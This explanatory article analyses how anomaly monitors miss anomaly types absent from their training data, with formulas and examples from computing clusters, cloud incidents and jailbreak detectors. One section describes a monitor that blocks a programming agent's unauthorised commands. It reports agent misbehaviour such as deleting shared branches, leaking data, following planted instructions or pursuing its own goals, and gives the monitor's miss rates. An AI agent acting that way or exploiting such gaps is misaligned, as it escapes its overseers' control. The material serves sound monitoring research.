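# Anomaly monitors trained on few anomaly types: how unseen types cause failures in deployment, and how to measure the gap

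## What an anomaly monitor is and how it is trained

An anomaly monitor is a model that reads a system's inputs, outputs or telemetry (the measurements a machine reports about itself) and flags cases that look abnormal. Factories use monitors to find defective parts, data centres to find failing machines, and AI companies to catch harmful actions by language models. Many monitors learn from examples of past anomalies, but these examples usually cover only a few kinds. Once deployed, the system produces other kinds, which the monitor may miss. How often this happens, and how to estimate it before deployment, depend first on how the monitor turns data into alarms and what it was trained on.

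### Two monitors

A computing cluster is a large set of machines, or nodes, that run jobs for many users. *INSIGHT-HPC* (Kadel, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a monitor for a research cluster with 118 compute nodes. Every minute, the monitor receives each node's temperatures, fan speed and power draw, and the list of jobs running on it. In one test, the researchers injected a fault that made an idle node draw 130 watts too much for 240 minutes, and the monitor's alert covered the same period. High power draw is not always a fault. When a user's job pushed another node from 690 watts to bursts near 915 watts, the monitor's first stage reacted, but later stages matched the rise to an ordinary workload and suppressed the alert.

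The AI case concerns agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second language model that monitors the company's programming agent. Before the agent runs a command that could do damage, the monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands so far, and decides whether the user authorised the next one. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of a code base), and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, so the monitor should block the command. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the monitor's input so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve a command.

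In August 2026 Anthropic turned this monitor on by default for its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the monitor with human reviewers. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers refused 143 of these commands, and the monitor blocked 937. The testers worked in a practice environment and had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless.

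### From data to alarm

Most monitors give each case an *anomaly score*, where a higher score means a more abnormal case. One common way to compute the score is with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress normal data and then rebuild it. The network learns to rebuild patterns that are common in its training data, but it should do badly on unfamiliar ones, so the size of the error can serve as the score. Kadel and colleagues use an autoencoder as one component of their monitor. The autoencoder rebuilds 30-minute windows of telemetry, and its score for each minute is the average gap between the real and rebuilt measurements.

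A score becomes an alarm when it passes a *threshold*. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, define the two resulting error measures. With s(x) for the score of a case x, and τ for the threshold:

false positive rate = P( s(x) > τ, given that x is normal )

recall = P( s(x) > τ, given that x is an anomaly )

The *false positive rate*, or false alarm rate, is the fraction of normal cases that the monitor flags, and *recall* is the fraction of anomalies that it flags. The miss rate is one minus recall. Raising the threshold lowers both the false positive rate and recall, so builders usually decide first what false positive rate they will accept. If they accept 1%, for example, they can score 10,000 normal cases that the monitor did not train on and set the threshold so that only 100 of them score above it. They then measure recall by scoring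 a set of known anomalies and counting how many score above the threshold.

Anomalies are used only in that last step. Normal data, which is plentiful, determines the threshold and the false positive rate. Recall is always measured on a particular collection of anomalies, so a monitor with 95% recall on its builders' collection may do much worse on anomalies that appear later.

Builders differ in how strict a threshold they choose. Prodigy, an earlier cluster monitor that Kadel and colleagues use for comparison, has its threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on healthy data. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark of detectors for disturbances to a trained agent, sets the threshold for one of its detectors at the highest score on any held-out normal case. This keeps false alarms very low, but the detector will miss subtle anomalies.

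The cluster monitor's three alert levels show that a stricter threshold gives fewer false alerts but misses more events. At the strictest threshold, 98% of alerts matched a real event and recall was 53%. At the middle one the figures were 91% and 82%, and at the loosest 81% and 90%. Anthropic faced the same trade-off and built its monitor in two stages. In Anthropic's test set, a quick first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of the real dangerous ones. A slower second stage reviews the blocked actions, which lowers the false positive rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. Which error matters more depends on the application. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) contrasts a missed bacterium in food with a missed bubble in paint.

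A threshold also gives its intended false positive rate only on normal data similar to the data used to set it. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a language model past its safety training. They set thresholds to give a 5% false positive rate on a tidy collection of harmless instructions. On prompts from real users, one detector's false positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model.

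### What AUC measures and what it hides

The usual measure for comparing monitors without choosing a threshold is the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case. *Registration is a Powerful Rotation-Invariance Learner for 3D Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives a formula that calculates AUC as the share of all possible pairs of one anomaly and one normal case in which the anomaly scores higher. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

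A deployed monitor uses a single threshold, and its recall at that threshold can be close to zero even when its AUC is high. If every anomaly scores higher than 94% of normal cases and lower than the other 6%, the AUC is 0.94. But a threshold that allows 5% false positives is above every anomaly's score, so the monitor catches none of them.

Tehabsim and colleagues saw something close to this in their experiments. On one family of jailbreaks, a detector had an AUC of 0.942 with one language model and 0.918 with another. At thresholds meant to give a 5% false positive rate, it caught 11% of that family with the first model and 0.2% with the second. With the first model, the family's scores sat in a narrow band just under the threshold, so letting the false positive rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6% would have raised recall from 11% to 100%.

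A middling AUC can also make a monitor seem more useful than it is. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested simple detectors on surveillance video and found an average AUC of 0.70 when the camera scene was the same in training and testing. To catch 90% of the anomalous frames, a typical detector would raise about 26,000 false alarms per hour of video, which contains 36,000 frames at ten frames a second. Rashidi deliberately used a simple method, so better detectors would do better. AUC is still a fair measure of whether a monitor ranks anomalies above normal cases, but it is a poor guide to how many alarms the monitor will raise.

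### Ways to train a monitor

A *normal-only detector* learns from normal data alone and flags departures from it. Examples include the autoencoder and a network trained to place all normal cases close to a single point, with the distance from that point as the score. Such a detector needs no anomalies for training and has no built-in bias toward one kind over another. However, it reacts to anything unusual, harmless or not, which is why the busy node above set off the first stage of the cluster monitor. Mittag and colleagues also point out the opposite weakness, that an autoencoder can sometimes rebuild abnormal inputs too well, which keeps the score low.

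A *supervised monitor* learns from normal data and labelled anomalies. The simplest version is an ordinary classifier that learns to tell the two apart. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2021) describes other methods that keep the single-point design and push known anomalies away from the point. The usual motive is the worry that a handful of known anomalies does not show a classifier what anomalies in general look like.

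Labels help once there are enough of them. Wheat and colleagues compared 14 detectors on simulated industrial data. With fewer than 20 faulty examples in training, methods that ignored the labels did best. From about 30 to 50 faulty examples onward, methods that used labels improved sharply, while extra healthy examples added little in most cases. The test faults came from the same simulated distribution as the training faults, so these thresholds apply when faults in deployment resemble those in training.

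Many working systems combine the two approaches. In the cluster monitor by Kadel and colleagues, the first three stages learn without anomaly labels, and a final classifier, trained on labelled events, selects which of their signals should trigger an alert. The whole system counts as a supervised monitor because labelled anomalies shape that final selection.

The third approach is to prompt a general language model without training it on labelled anomalies. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for AI agents, uses a prompt that describes the task and asks for a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The prompt tells the model to treat the score roughly as a probability and to avoid sticking to round numbers. Anthropic's monitor for its programming agent is also prompted, with long instructions that list what to block and explain how to judge whether a user gave permission.

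Past anomalies still influence a monitor that runs on a prompt, because the people who write the prompt write rules for the problems they know about. Anthropic adjusted its monitor to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had examples of those from internal testing, and it tuned the first stage against its set of real cases.

The research literature has no settled names for these approaches. Chalapathy and Chawla (2019), in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection*, use "semi-supervised" for training on normal data alone, as do Ye and colleagues, while Ruff and colleagues call this "unsupervised". *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls the use of "semi-supervised" for normal-only training "confusing terminology". It reserves the term for training on a mixture of unlabelled data and a few labelled cases, which Ye and colleagues would call "supervised".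 Kadel and colleagues classify one detector that learns only normal behaviour as "semi-supervised" and another, which likewise trains on healthy data, as "unsupervised". "Normal-only detector" and "supervised monitor" are safer terms because they distinguish detectors by whether labelled anomalies were used in training.

### Where labelled anomalies come from

Normal data accumulates during routine operation, but anomalies are rare. The dataset behind *RUAD* (2022), a monitor for a supercomputer, contains about 12 million normal samples and about 4,300 anomalous ones, or one anomaly in every 2,800 samples. Those labels were easy to get because they came from the machine's own reports of critical states. In other settings, people have to identify the anomalies. Wheat and colleagues note that a factory may need skilled staff or special equipment to confirm a defect, and that some tests destroy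 the product. Quality checks earlier on the line also make defect data harder to collect, because few defective parts reach the final inspection.

One source of labelled anomalies is the record of past incidents. The cluster study's test data included 29 failures from operators' records. Anthropic had 52 real cases of overeager actions. It says there were so few because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to capture and label the attempt. In all 52 cases, an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it. The set therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which are presumably the ones a monitor's builders would most like to know about.

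Researchers also produce anomalies deliberately. Kadel and colleagues added 140 injected faults to their 29 real ones. Some raised a node's idle power by 110 to 220 watts for several hours, some raised the temperature of the incoming air by 4 to 6 °C, and others stopped a sensor from reporting. The researchers state that these faults test selected signatures and don't cover the full range of failures in production. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to leak data, and later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions.

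Injecting artificial defects produces many examples and gives engineers control over them, but Wheat and colleagues raise two objections. An artificial defect may not look like a natural one, and an engineer can only create types of defect they already know about. Anthropic's monitor missed 5.7% of the synthetic leaks and 17% of the real overeager actions, which is consistent with the first objection. But the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the leaks being artificial, because the two sets contain different behaviour and the monitor missed only nine of the 52 real actions.

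### Anomaly types

An *anomaly type* is a category of anomaly in a stated taxonomy, such as "disk overload" for a computer or "data leak" for an AI agent. A *seen type* has examples in the monitor's training data and an *unseen type* has none. Both terms depend on the taxonomy, and there is usually more than one sensible choice. Chalapathy and Chawla, for instance, sort anomalies by their form in the data: a single odd point, a point that is odd only in its context, or a group that is odd only as a group. A failing fan could produce any of these forms, so sorting anomalies by form gives different types than sorting them by cause.

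Anthropic's account of its agent monitor classifies the same misbehaviour in two ways. The first is by cause: the agent was overeager, it made an honest mistake, it followed instructions that an outsider had planted in something it read, or it was pursuing a goal of its own. The second is by effect, with more than twenty rules about what to block, including mass deletion, disabling logs and sending data to strangers. Deleting a colleague's branches, for example, is "overeager" by cause and "destructive" by effect. A training set made up entirely of overeager actions would cover only one of the four causes, but it might include violations of most of the rules. A leak caused by planted instructions would then belong to a seen type by effect, even though its cause was unseen.

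## What it means for training data to cover production anomalies

Two numbers describe how well a training set matches the anomalies that a deployed system produces. *Type coverage* is the fraction of production anomaly types that have training examples. The *unseen share*, written u, is the fraction of production anomalies that belong to unseen types, meaning types with no training examples. Type coverage weights all types equally, while the unseen share weights each type by how often it occurs.

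A made-up computing cluster shows how to calculate them. Its operators have labelled 120 production incidents of 12 types, and its monitor was trained on three of those types: disk overload (40 incidents), network loss (20) and machine crashes (12). The nine types without training examples account for 20, 12, 6, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 incidents, or 48 in total. Type coverage is 3/12 = 25%, and u = 48/120 = 40%. The 40% describes only the recorded incidents. Types that have yet to occur would add to it, and estimating how much is a separate statistical problem.

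Type coverage does not determine u. Training on three of the twelve types gives 25% type coverage whether the nine missing types cause 2% of the cluster's incidents or 60%.

Real failure counts are so uneven that monitors with the same type coverage can have very different unseen shares. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted three months of incidents on the company's clusters for training language models. Excluding restarts that engineers made on purpose, their counts add up to 45,783 failures of 16 types. CUDA errors, which come from the software that runs programs on graphics processors (GPUs), made up 44% of the failures, and the nine rarest types together made up 7%. A monitor trained on the seven most common types would have a type coverage of 44% and an unseen share of 7%. Training on the seven rarest types would give the same type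 coverage but an unseen share of 97%. A monitor trained on every type except CUDA errors would have 94% type coverage and an unseen share of 44%.

The unseen share gives every anomaly equal weight, although rare types can do the most damage. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives ten examples of incident categories from a year at a Microsoft email service. The two categories rated most severe occurred three times and twice. A less severe one, in which a machine ran out of network ports, occurred 27 times. Operators who care mainly about damage can weight each anomaly by how much it does and calculate u from the weighted totals.

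### Openness

Open-set recognition is the branch of machine learning that deals with classifiers that meet new classes after training. Its standard measure of the mismatch comes from Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*:

openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes) )

The terms are the numbers of classes that have training examples, classes that appear in testing, and classes that the classifier has to identify. Openness is 0% when testing adds no new classes, and it approaches 100% as the number of new classes grows. The square root makes this increase gradual. Scheirer and colleagues left out the number of training examples per class because they reasoned that it affects a particular classifier's accuracy and is not a property of the problem.

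In *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) point out that the formula can give a negative openness, which makes no sense. With 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes, it gives about −5%. They replace the number of target classes in the formula with the number of training classes. These numbers are equal in most studies, so the two formulas usually agree. For the made-up cluster, openness is 1 − √(6/15), or 37%.

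The corrected formula depends only on the ratio of training classes to testing classes. When every training class also appears in testing, that ratio is type coverage, and with c for type coverage the formula becomes:

openness = 1 − √( 2c / (1 + c) )

Openness is then type coverage on a different scale, so it also ignores frequency. The two ByteDance monitors with unseen shares of 7% and 97% both have an openness of 22%. This does little harm on a benchmark with equally many test examples of each class, because u is then 1 − c. It matters more when openness is used to design a classifier. Geng and colleagues describe a classifier that rejects an input as unknown when its score falls below a threshold, with a recommended threshold of half the openness. This threshold is the same whether the missing classes are rare or common.

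### From the unseen share to recall

The unseen share is useful because it links recall on a test set to recall in production. Every production anomaly belongs either to a seen type, with probability 1 − u, or to an unseen type, with probability u. The probability that the monitor flags a random anomaly is therefore a weighted average:

overall recall = (1 − u) × recall on seen types + u × recall on unseen types

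Suppose that, at a single threshold, the cluster's monitor catches 99% of incidents of seen types and 13% of incidents of unseen types. Seen types make up 60% of incidents, so overall recall is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.13, or about 65%. On a test set that contains only the three seen types, the monitor's measured recall would be 99%.

Rearranging the formula gives the size of the error:

test recall − overall recall = u × (recall on seen types − recall on unseen types)

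The error here is 0.4 × 86, or about 34 percentage points. Because it is a product, it is small if either factor is small. The same monitor's overall recall would be 97% with u at 2% and 47% with u at 60%. A detector trained only on normal data has no seen anomaly types, so its u is 100%, but it can still work well if its recall on unseen types is high.

The 13% is an average over nine types, and it can hide large differences between them. For example, the monitor could be catching all six incidents of one unseen type and none of the other 42.

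The formula also helps decide which examples to collect next. The table compares four training sets for the cluster, with recall held at 99% on seen types and 13% on unseen ones.

| Types with training examples | Type coverage | Openness | Unseen share | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original three (40, 20 and 12 incidents) | 25% | 37% | 40% | 65% |
| The original three and the missing type with 20 incidents | 33% | 29% | 23% | 79% |
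| The original three and the three types with 1 incident each | 50% | 18% | 38% | 67% |
| Only the three types with 1 incident each | 25% | 37% | 98% | 15% |

Adding three rare types doubles type coverage but raises overall recall by two points, while adding one common type raises recall by 14 points. In practice, recall on the remaining unseen types would probably change too, because new training examples affect how the monitor scores other anomalies.

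### Other changes between training and production

Unseen types are one of several reasons a monitor can do worse in production than in testing. Another is a change in normal data. ByteDance's engineers deliberately restarted training jobs 9,582 times in the three months that Wan and colleagues studied, mainly to speed up the code or try new settings, so a healthy job may look different from one month to the next. Even if u is zero, a monitor that learned the old pattern may raise more false alarms, as Tehabsim and colleagues' jailbreak detectors did on real users' prompts. Developers can fix this by collecting fresh normal data.

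Known types can also become more or less common. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) classifies the interruptions to a training job at Meta that ran on about 32,000 GPUs. Faulty GPU computation had been the leading cause, but it fell to fourth place, at 7.4% of interruptions, after engineers fixed specific failures and isolated malfunctioning GPUs. Failures of devices on PCIe, the standard connection for GPUs and drives inside a server, rose from a negligible share of interruptions to 18%.

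If a monitor has examples of every type, a shift like this matters only to the extent that recall differs between types. But if a monitor had examples of everything except PCIe failures, its unseen share would have risen from almost nothing to 18%, even though no new type had appeared and type coverage had not changed. Such shifts can happen quickly. At the Microsoft email service, one category of incident occurred 22 times within a week, so u for that week could differ greatly from u for the year.

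A known type can also change in appearance. Salpekar and colleagues report that a growing number of solid-state drive failures came from a firmware bug that put drives into read-only mode. A monitor trained on earlier drive failures has seen the type but may not recognise this form of it. If it doesn't, recall on that type falls while the unseen share stays the same.

Standard methods for adapting a model to changed data usually require some knowledge of the new data. Ye and colleagues compare anomaly detection with "domain adaptation", in which the builder knows the distribution of the new data and sometimes also its classes. Builders of anomaly monitors generally know neither, so they cannot tell in advance which of these changes to prepare for.

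### How the taxonomy changes the numbers

Whether an anomaly type counts as seen depends on the taxonomy, so dividing types more finely can create unseen ones. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026) injected 400 failures into a demonstration web shop and sorted them into nine categories, which they divided into 18 fault types. A monitor trained on only the most common fault type in each category would have 100% type coverage by category, and u would be zero. By fault type, its coverage would be 50%, and u would be 41% if production had the same mix as the benchmark, even though the monitor would catch the same failures.

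Redrawing the boundaries between anomaly types can change both the unseen share, u, and recall on unseen types, but it does not change overall recall. Suppose an engineer splits the made-up cluster's disk overloads into two types, one with 28 incidents and all of the training examples, and one with 12 incidents and no training examples. If the two types look alike, the monitor still catches 99% of the 12. The unseen share rises from 40% to 50% and recall on unseen types rises from 13% to 30%, but overall recall stays at 65%. A figure for u is therefore hard to interpret without the recall on the same unseen types.

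A coarse taxonomy can hide a change in the types of failure that occur. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a training run in which hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions. The share was also 78% in the later Meta job, and only the counts by component show that PCIe failures had become common.

Some anomaly types missing from the training data closely resemble types that are in it. Ye and colleagues trained a detector of radio spectrum misuse with examples of a single anomaly type, labelled NB-10ms. Its recall on NB-5ms, a similar type with no training examples, was over 93%, compared with almost zero for a detector trained only on normal data. The taxonomy by Cai and colleagues probably contains similar cases. It puts high processor load in three categories, depending on whether the load affects a whole machine, a single service or the Java runtime. A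 monitor that reads total processor load might catch all three after training on one.

Which differences between anomalies matter depends on the monitor's task and the data it reads. Wan and colleagues traced 21 of 26 recent hangs in large training jobs at ByteDance to infrastructure and the other five to users' code. A monitor that checks whether a job is making progress can catch both kinds with the same signal, but a model that has to name the cause needs examples of each.

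At the Microsoft email service, 163 of 653 incidents, or 25%, had a new category of root cause. The categories were narrow. One, for example, covered spammers who created fake customer accounts that used a certificate domain. The 25% figure is a fair estimate of the share of incidents that are of an unseen type for a model that diagnoses causes. The share is probably lower for a monitor that only has to detect that something is wrong, because incidents with different causes often had similar symptoms.

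Measuring similarity between incidents avoids categories but still requires a cut-off. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) compares new incidents with past ones on a relevance scale. For 10.7% of incidents, even the best match scored below 0.2, and the paper calls these "entirely unique". Only 18.8% had a match above 0.8, so using 0.8 as the cut-off for "familiar" would make 81% of the incidents count as new.

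An anomaly type can also be partly known without any training examples. Geng and colleagues use the term "unknown known classes" for those that have no training examples but do have a description or other side information. For Anthropic's prompted monitor, a kind of harm that nobody has yet recorded is such a class if a written rule covers it. The type still counts as unseen, but recall on it may be much higher than on a type that no rule mentions, such as a new category of harm that appears after a chatbot's filter is deployed.

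The most useful taxonomy for a monitor's builders groups anomalies that look alike in the monitor's input data. The builders should choose the taxonomy before they see the test results, because otherwise they can merge or split types until the coverage looks good.

### Gaps in operations datasets

Public datasets for IT monitoring often contain only a few fault types. One widely used dataset consists of logs, the text records that programs write as they run, from Hadoop, software that spreads the processing of large datasets over many computers. According to *Loghub* (He, He and Zhu, 2020), the logs come from two test programs run on five machines, first without faults and then with three types of injected failure: switching off a server, disconnecting a server from the network, and filling up a server's disk.

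In *AnomalyGen*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2025) argue that real anomalies are far more varied than this, citing earlier work for an "order of magnitude gap" that they do not measure themselves. Even if that figure is accurate, it describes type coverage and does not determine u, because the three injected failures may be common ones. On ByteDance's clusters, for example, lack of disk space alone caused 6% of failures.

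The situation is similar for microservices, applications built from many small programs that call one another. *AnoMod* (Ping, Mazhar and colleagues, 2026) compares its own dataset with seven earlier ones, including *RCAEval* (2024), a collection of 735 failures. The table gives the paper's counts of fault types.

| Dataset | Fault types | Kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Eadro | 3 | Performance |
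| Nezha | 3 | Performance (2), code defects (1) |
| Multi-source | 3 | Service |
| AIOps'21 | 7 | Performance |
| *RCAEval* | 11 | Performance (6), code defects (5) |
| AnoMod | 12 | Performance, service, database and code logic (3 each) |
| DeepTraLog | 14 | Interaction (6), configuration (4), code defects (4) |
| LO2 | No count given | API errors |

None of the seven earlier datasets has a group of database faults, although Ping and colleagues name running out of database connections as a common problem in real systems. Having more fault types also does not always mean better coverage of production anomalies. DeepTraLog has the most types, with 14, but none are performance faults, which dominate several of the other datasets. If most production incidents are performance problems, a monitor trained on DeepTraLog could face a larger share of unseen anomalies than one trained on Eadro's three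 types. A large number of failures does not guarantee variety either, since *RCAEval* has on average 67 failures for each of its 11 types.

Research on finding the causes of failures has used similarly few fault types. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) tests methods on five: processor, memory and disk problems, network delay, and packet loss. It calls this a significant improvement over earlier studies, which typically used two or three.

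Some newer datasets are broader. The dataset by Cai and colleagues has 18 fault types and includes faults in the storage systems behind the web shop. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) presents 302 incidents in eight fault categories, or 44 types if you count the same fault in different services separately. But both datasets consist of injected faults, so they contain only failures their designers thought of.

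Production evidence suggests that monitors designed for one kind of service can miss problems in another. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly four years of incidents at Microsoft. Engineers or customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Many of the monitors for generative AI services were adapted from ones built for other kinds of service, and users were often the ones who noticed when a model gave poor or invalid answers.

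These figures do not measure u directly. A person may report an incident of a seen type that the monitor missed. Almost half of the AI services were also still in development or preview, when monitoring may be less complete. The AI services had a higher false alarm rate too (11.0% against 3.8%), which unfamiliar normal behaviour could explain but unseen anomaly types cannot.

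## Why a trained monitor misses anomaly types it has not seen

A monitor can catch 99% of anomalies of the types it was trained on and still score an unseen type as normal. It learns how normal cases differ from the anomalies in its training data, and an unseen type may differ from normal in some other way. Training on known anomalies sometimes even lowers recall on other types below that of a detector trained only on normal cases.

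### Open and closed normal regions

*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with blood pressure. A classifier learns from healthy patients and from sick patients who all have high blood pressure. It then labels a patient with very low blood pressure as healthy, because no sick patient in the training data had a similar reading.

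Some made-up numbers show how this happens. Suppose healthy readings follow a bell curve with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10, the sick patients' readings follow one with a mean of 170 and the same standard deviation, and the two groups are equally large. The best possible classifier compares how likely a reading is under each curve:

log( likelihood if healthy / likelihood if sick ) = 72.5 − 0.5 × reading

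The result is positive for every reading below 145, so the classifier labels all of those patients healthy. A reading of 120 is about 270,000 times more likely under the healthy curve than under the high-blood-pressure curve, and a reading of 70 is about 19 quadrillion times more likely. The classifier therefore gives the patient in danger a higher probability of being healthy than it gives a typical healthy patient. A reading of 70 is extremely rare among healthy patients, but it is even rarer among patients with high blood pressure, and the classifier only compares those two likelihoods. A normal-only detector that measures distance from 120 would flag 70, which is five standard deviations away.

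The classifier's normal region has no lower limit, whereas the normal-only detector's region is bounded on both sides. Real monitors use many measurements at once, so there are many more directions in which a normal region can be left open, with no limit.

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, showed the same contrast with two-dimensional toy data. The data contains mostly normal points and a few labelled anomalies, and new anomalies appear in the bottom left corner at test time. A classifier trained on this data learns to recognise only anomalies similar to the labelled ones. Ruff and colleagues attribute this to the "cluster assumption" behind classifiers, that similar points tend to belong to the same class. Normal points do resemble one another, but anomalies need not, since anything that is not normal is an anomaly.

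A second toy figure, in Ruff and colleagues' later study of image detectors, compares two neural networks trained on the same example anomalies. The first is an ordinary classifier, which divides its feature space (the network's internal representation of the data) with a flat surface, so the normal region is unbounded. The second uses a spherical boundary. It sets the probability that a case is normal to exp(−‖z‖²), where z is the case's position in feature space, so the probability falls with distance from the centre in every direction. On the toy data, the spherical network learns a compact normal region, while the classifier's regions generalise poorly to new anomalies.

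*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that open regions are unavoidable in a large family of networks, classifiers built from ReLU units. These units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. A network built from them splits the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and acts as a linear function within each. The outermost regions extend to infinity, and an input that moves far enough in almost any direction enters one and stays there. As it moves further, each class's score changes at a constant rate, so one class pulls ahead and the network's confidence in it approaches 100%.

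Under the theorem, the classifier will be nearly certain about an extreme anomaly of an unseen type, but it could label it "normal" or "anomalous", depending on the direction in which the anomaly is extreme. Asking a person to review the cases where the classifier is unsure would therefore not catch these errors. Hein and colleagues also prove that a different design, whose outputs depend on distance to the training examples, becomes uncertain far from them. The theorem about ReLU networks assumes that input values can be arbitrarily large, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

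*Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues, 2014) measured the effect of unseen anomaly types in an early controlled experiment. The synthetic training data contained two clusters of normal points and one cluster of anomalies. When the test data had the same clusters, classifier-based methods clearly beat a normal-only detector. When the test data also included two new anomaly clusters, the same methods did worse than the normal-only detector, regardless of how much of the training data was labeled. The normal-only detector itself had a detection rate of only about 40%. The best results came from a method that kept a closed region around normal data and used the labels to adjust its boundary, an approach that later training methods have developed further.

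### Relative scoring bias and the break-even point

Ye and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure. They give every monitor the same false positive rate and compare recall. A monitor's *scoring bias* is the gap between its recall and the best recall that any model of its class could reach at that rate. Nobody knows the best possible recall in practice, but it cancels out when one monitor's bias is subtracted from another's. The difference is the *relative scoring bias*:

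relative scoring bias = bias of monitor A − bias of monitor B = recall of B − recall of A

If A is a normal-only detector and B is a supervised monitor, a positive value means the labelled anomalies helped. The sign can differ between anomaly types.

If the scores follow bell curves, a formula gives recall directly. Let normal cases have scores with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and let anomalies have scores with mean μₐ and standard deviation σₐ. Write Φ(x) for the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z for the point that leaves the accepted false positive rate above it, which is 1.645 for a rate of 5%. The threshold is then μ₀ + zσ₀, and

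recall = 1 − Φ( (μ₀ + zσ₀ − μₐ) / σₐ )

The relative scoring bias is this recall for monitor B minus the same quantity for monitor A.

Suppose normal cases have a mean score of 0 under both monitors, every standard deviation is 1, and the false positive rate is 5%. The normal-only detector scores all anomalies alike, while the supervised monitor scores seen types high and unseen types barely above normal.

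| Monitor | Anomalies | Mean score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-only | All types | 2 | 64% |
| Supervised | Seen types | 4 | 99% |
| Supervised | Unseen types | 0.5 | 13% |

The relative scoring bias is +35 percentage points on seen types and −51 on unseen ones. Which monitor catches more anomalies overall depends on u, the unseen share. They tie when

u = (supervised recall on seen types − normal-only recall) / (supervised recall on seen types − supervised recall on unseen types)

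This gives 35/86, or about 41%. The monitor in the made-up computing cluster had the same recall figures and a u of 40%, so its overall recall would be barely higher than the normal-only detector's. If u were 60%, the normal-only detector's recall would be 17 percentage points higher than the monitor's.

The 41% break-even point depends on these assumptions. If operators accept only 1% false positives, recall falls to 37% for the normal-only detector, and to 95% on seen types and 3% on unseen types for the supervised monitor. The break-even point then rises to 63%, because the stricter threshold reduces the normal-only detector's recall most. A better normal-only detector lowers the break-even point. If its mean anomaly score were 3 instead of 2, its recall at 5% false positives would be 91%, and the break-even point would be u = 9%.

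A benchmark's designers can therefore influence which monitor scores best by choosing u. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) makes this choice explicit in one test, which trains detectors on a single known anomaly class and controls the proportion of unknown classes in the test data.

Ye and colleagues found that scores roughly followed a bell curve on artificial data but less closely on real data, so measuring recall directly is safer than assuming a bell curve. They also prove how many test cases a reliable comparison needs.

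### What happened when researchers trained on one anomaly type

Ye and colleagues tested six models on three datasets: small grey images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), satellite images of soil (StatLog), and recordings of cellular radio signals. In each dataset they chose one class as normal and one as the training anomaly, then measured recall separately on every other class. Two of the models were normal-only detectors: an autoencoder and Deep SVDD, which places normal cases close to a single point. The other four were supervised versions of these two, including Deep SAD, which extends Deep SVDD. They set all thresholds to give a 5% false positive rate.

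The radio data contains normal use and four kinds of attack. Two are narrowband (NB-10ms and NB-5ms) and two are wideband (WB-los and WB-nlos). The table gives recall for Deep SVDD and for two Deep SAD monitors, each trained on a different attack.

| Attack | Normal data only | Normal data and NB-10ms | Normal data and WB-los |
|---|---|---|---|
| NB-10ms | 3% | 99% | 6% |
| NB-5ms | 2% | 93% | 3% |
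| WB-nlos | 99% | 38% | 100% |
| WB-los | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Training on NB-10ms improved the monitor's results on NB-5ms, but it also made the monitor miss half or more of the wideband attacks, nearly all of which the normal-only detector had caught. The three other supervised models also had much lower recall on wideband attacks than their normal-only counterparts.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the mix of attacks. If all four types are equally common, u is 75%, yet overall recall rises from 51% to 70%. The supervised monitor does worse only if wideband attacks make up more than about 63% of attacks. The break-even point is this high because the training improves recall on NB-5ms, even though it is an unseen type.

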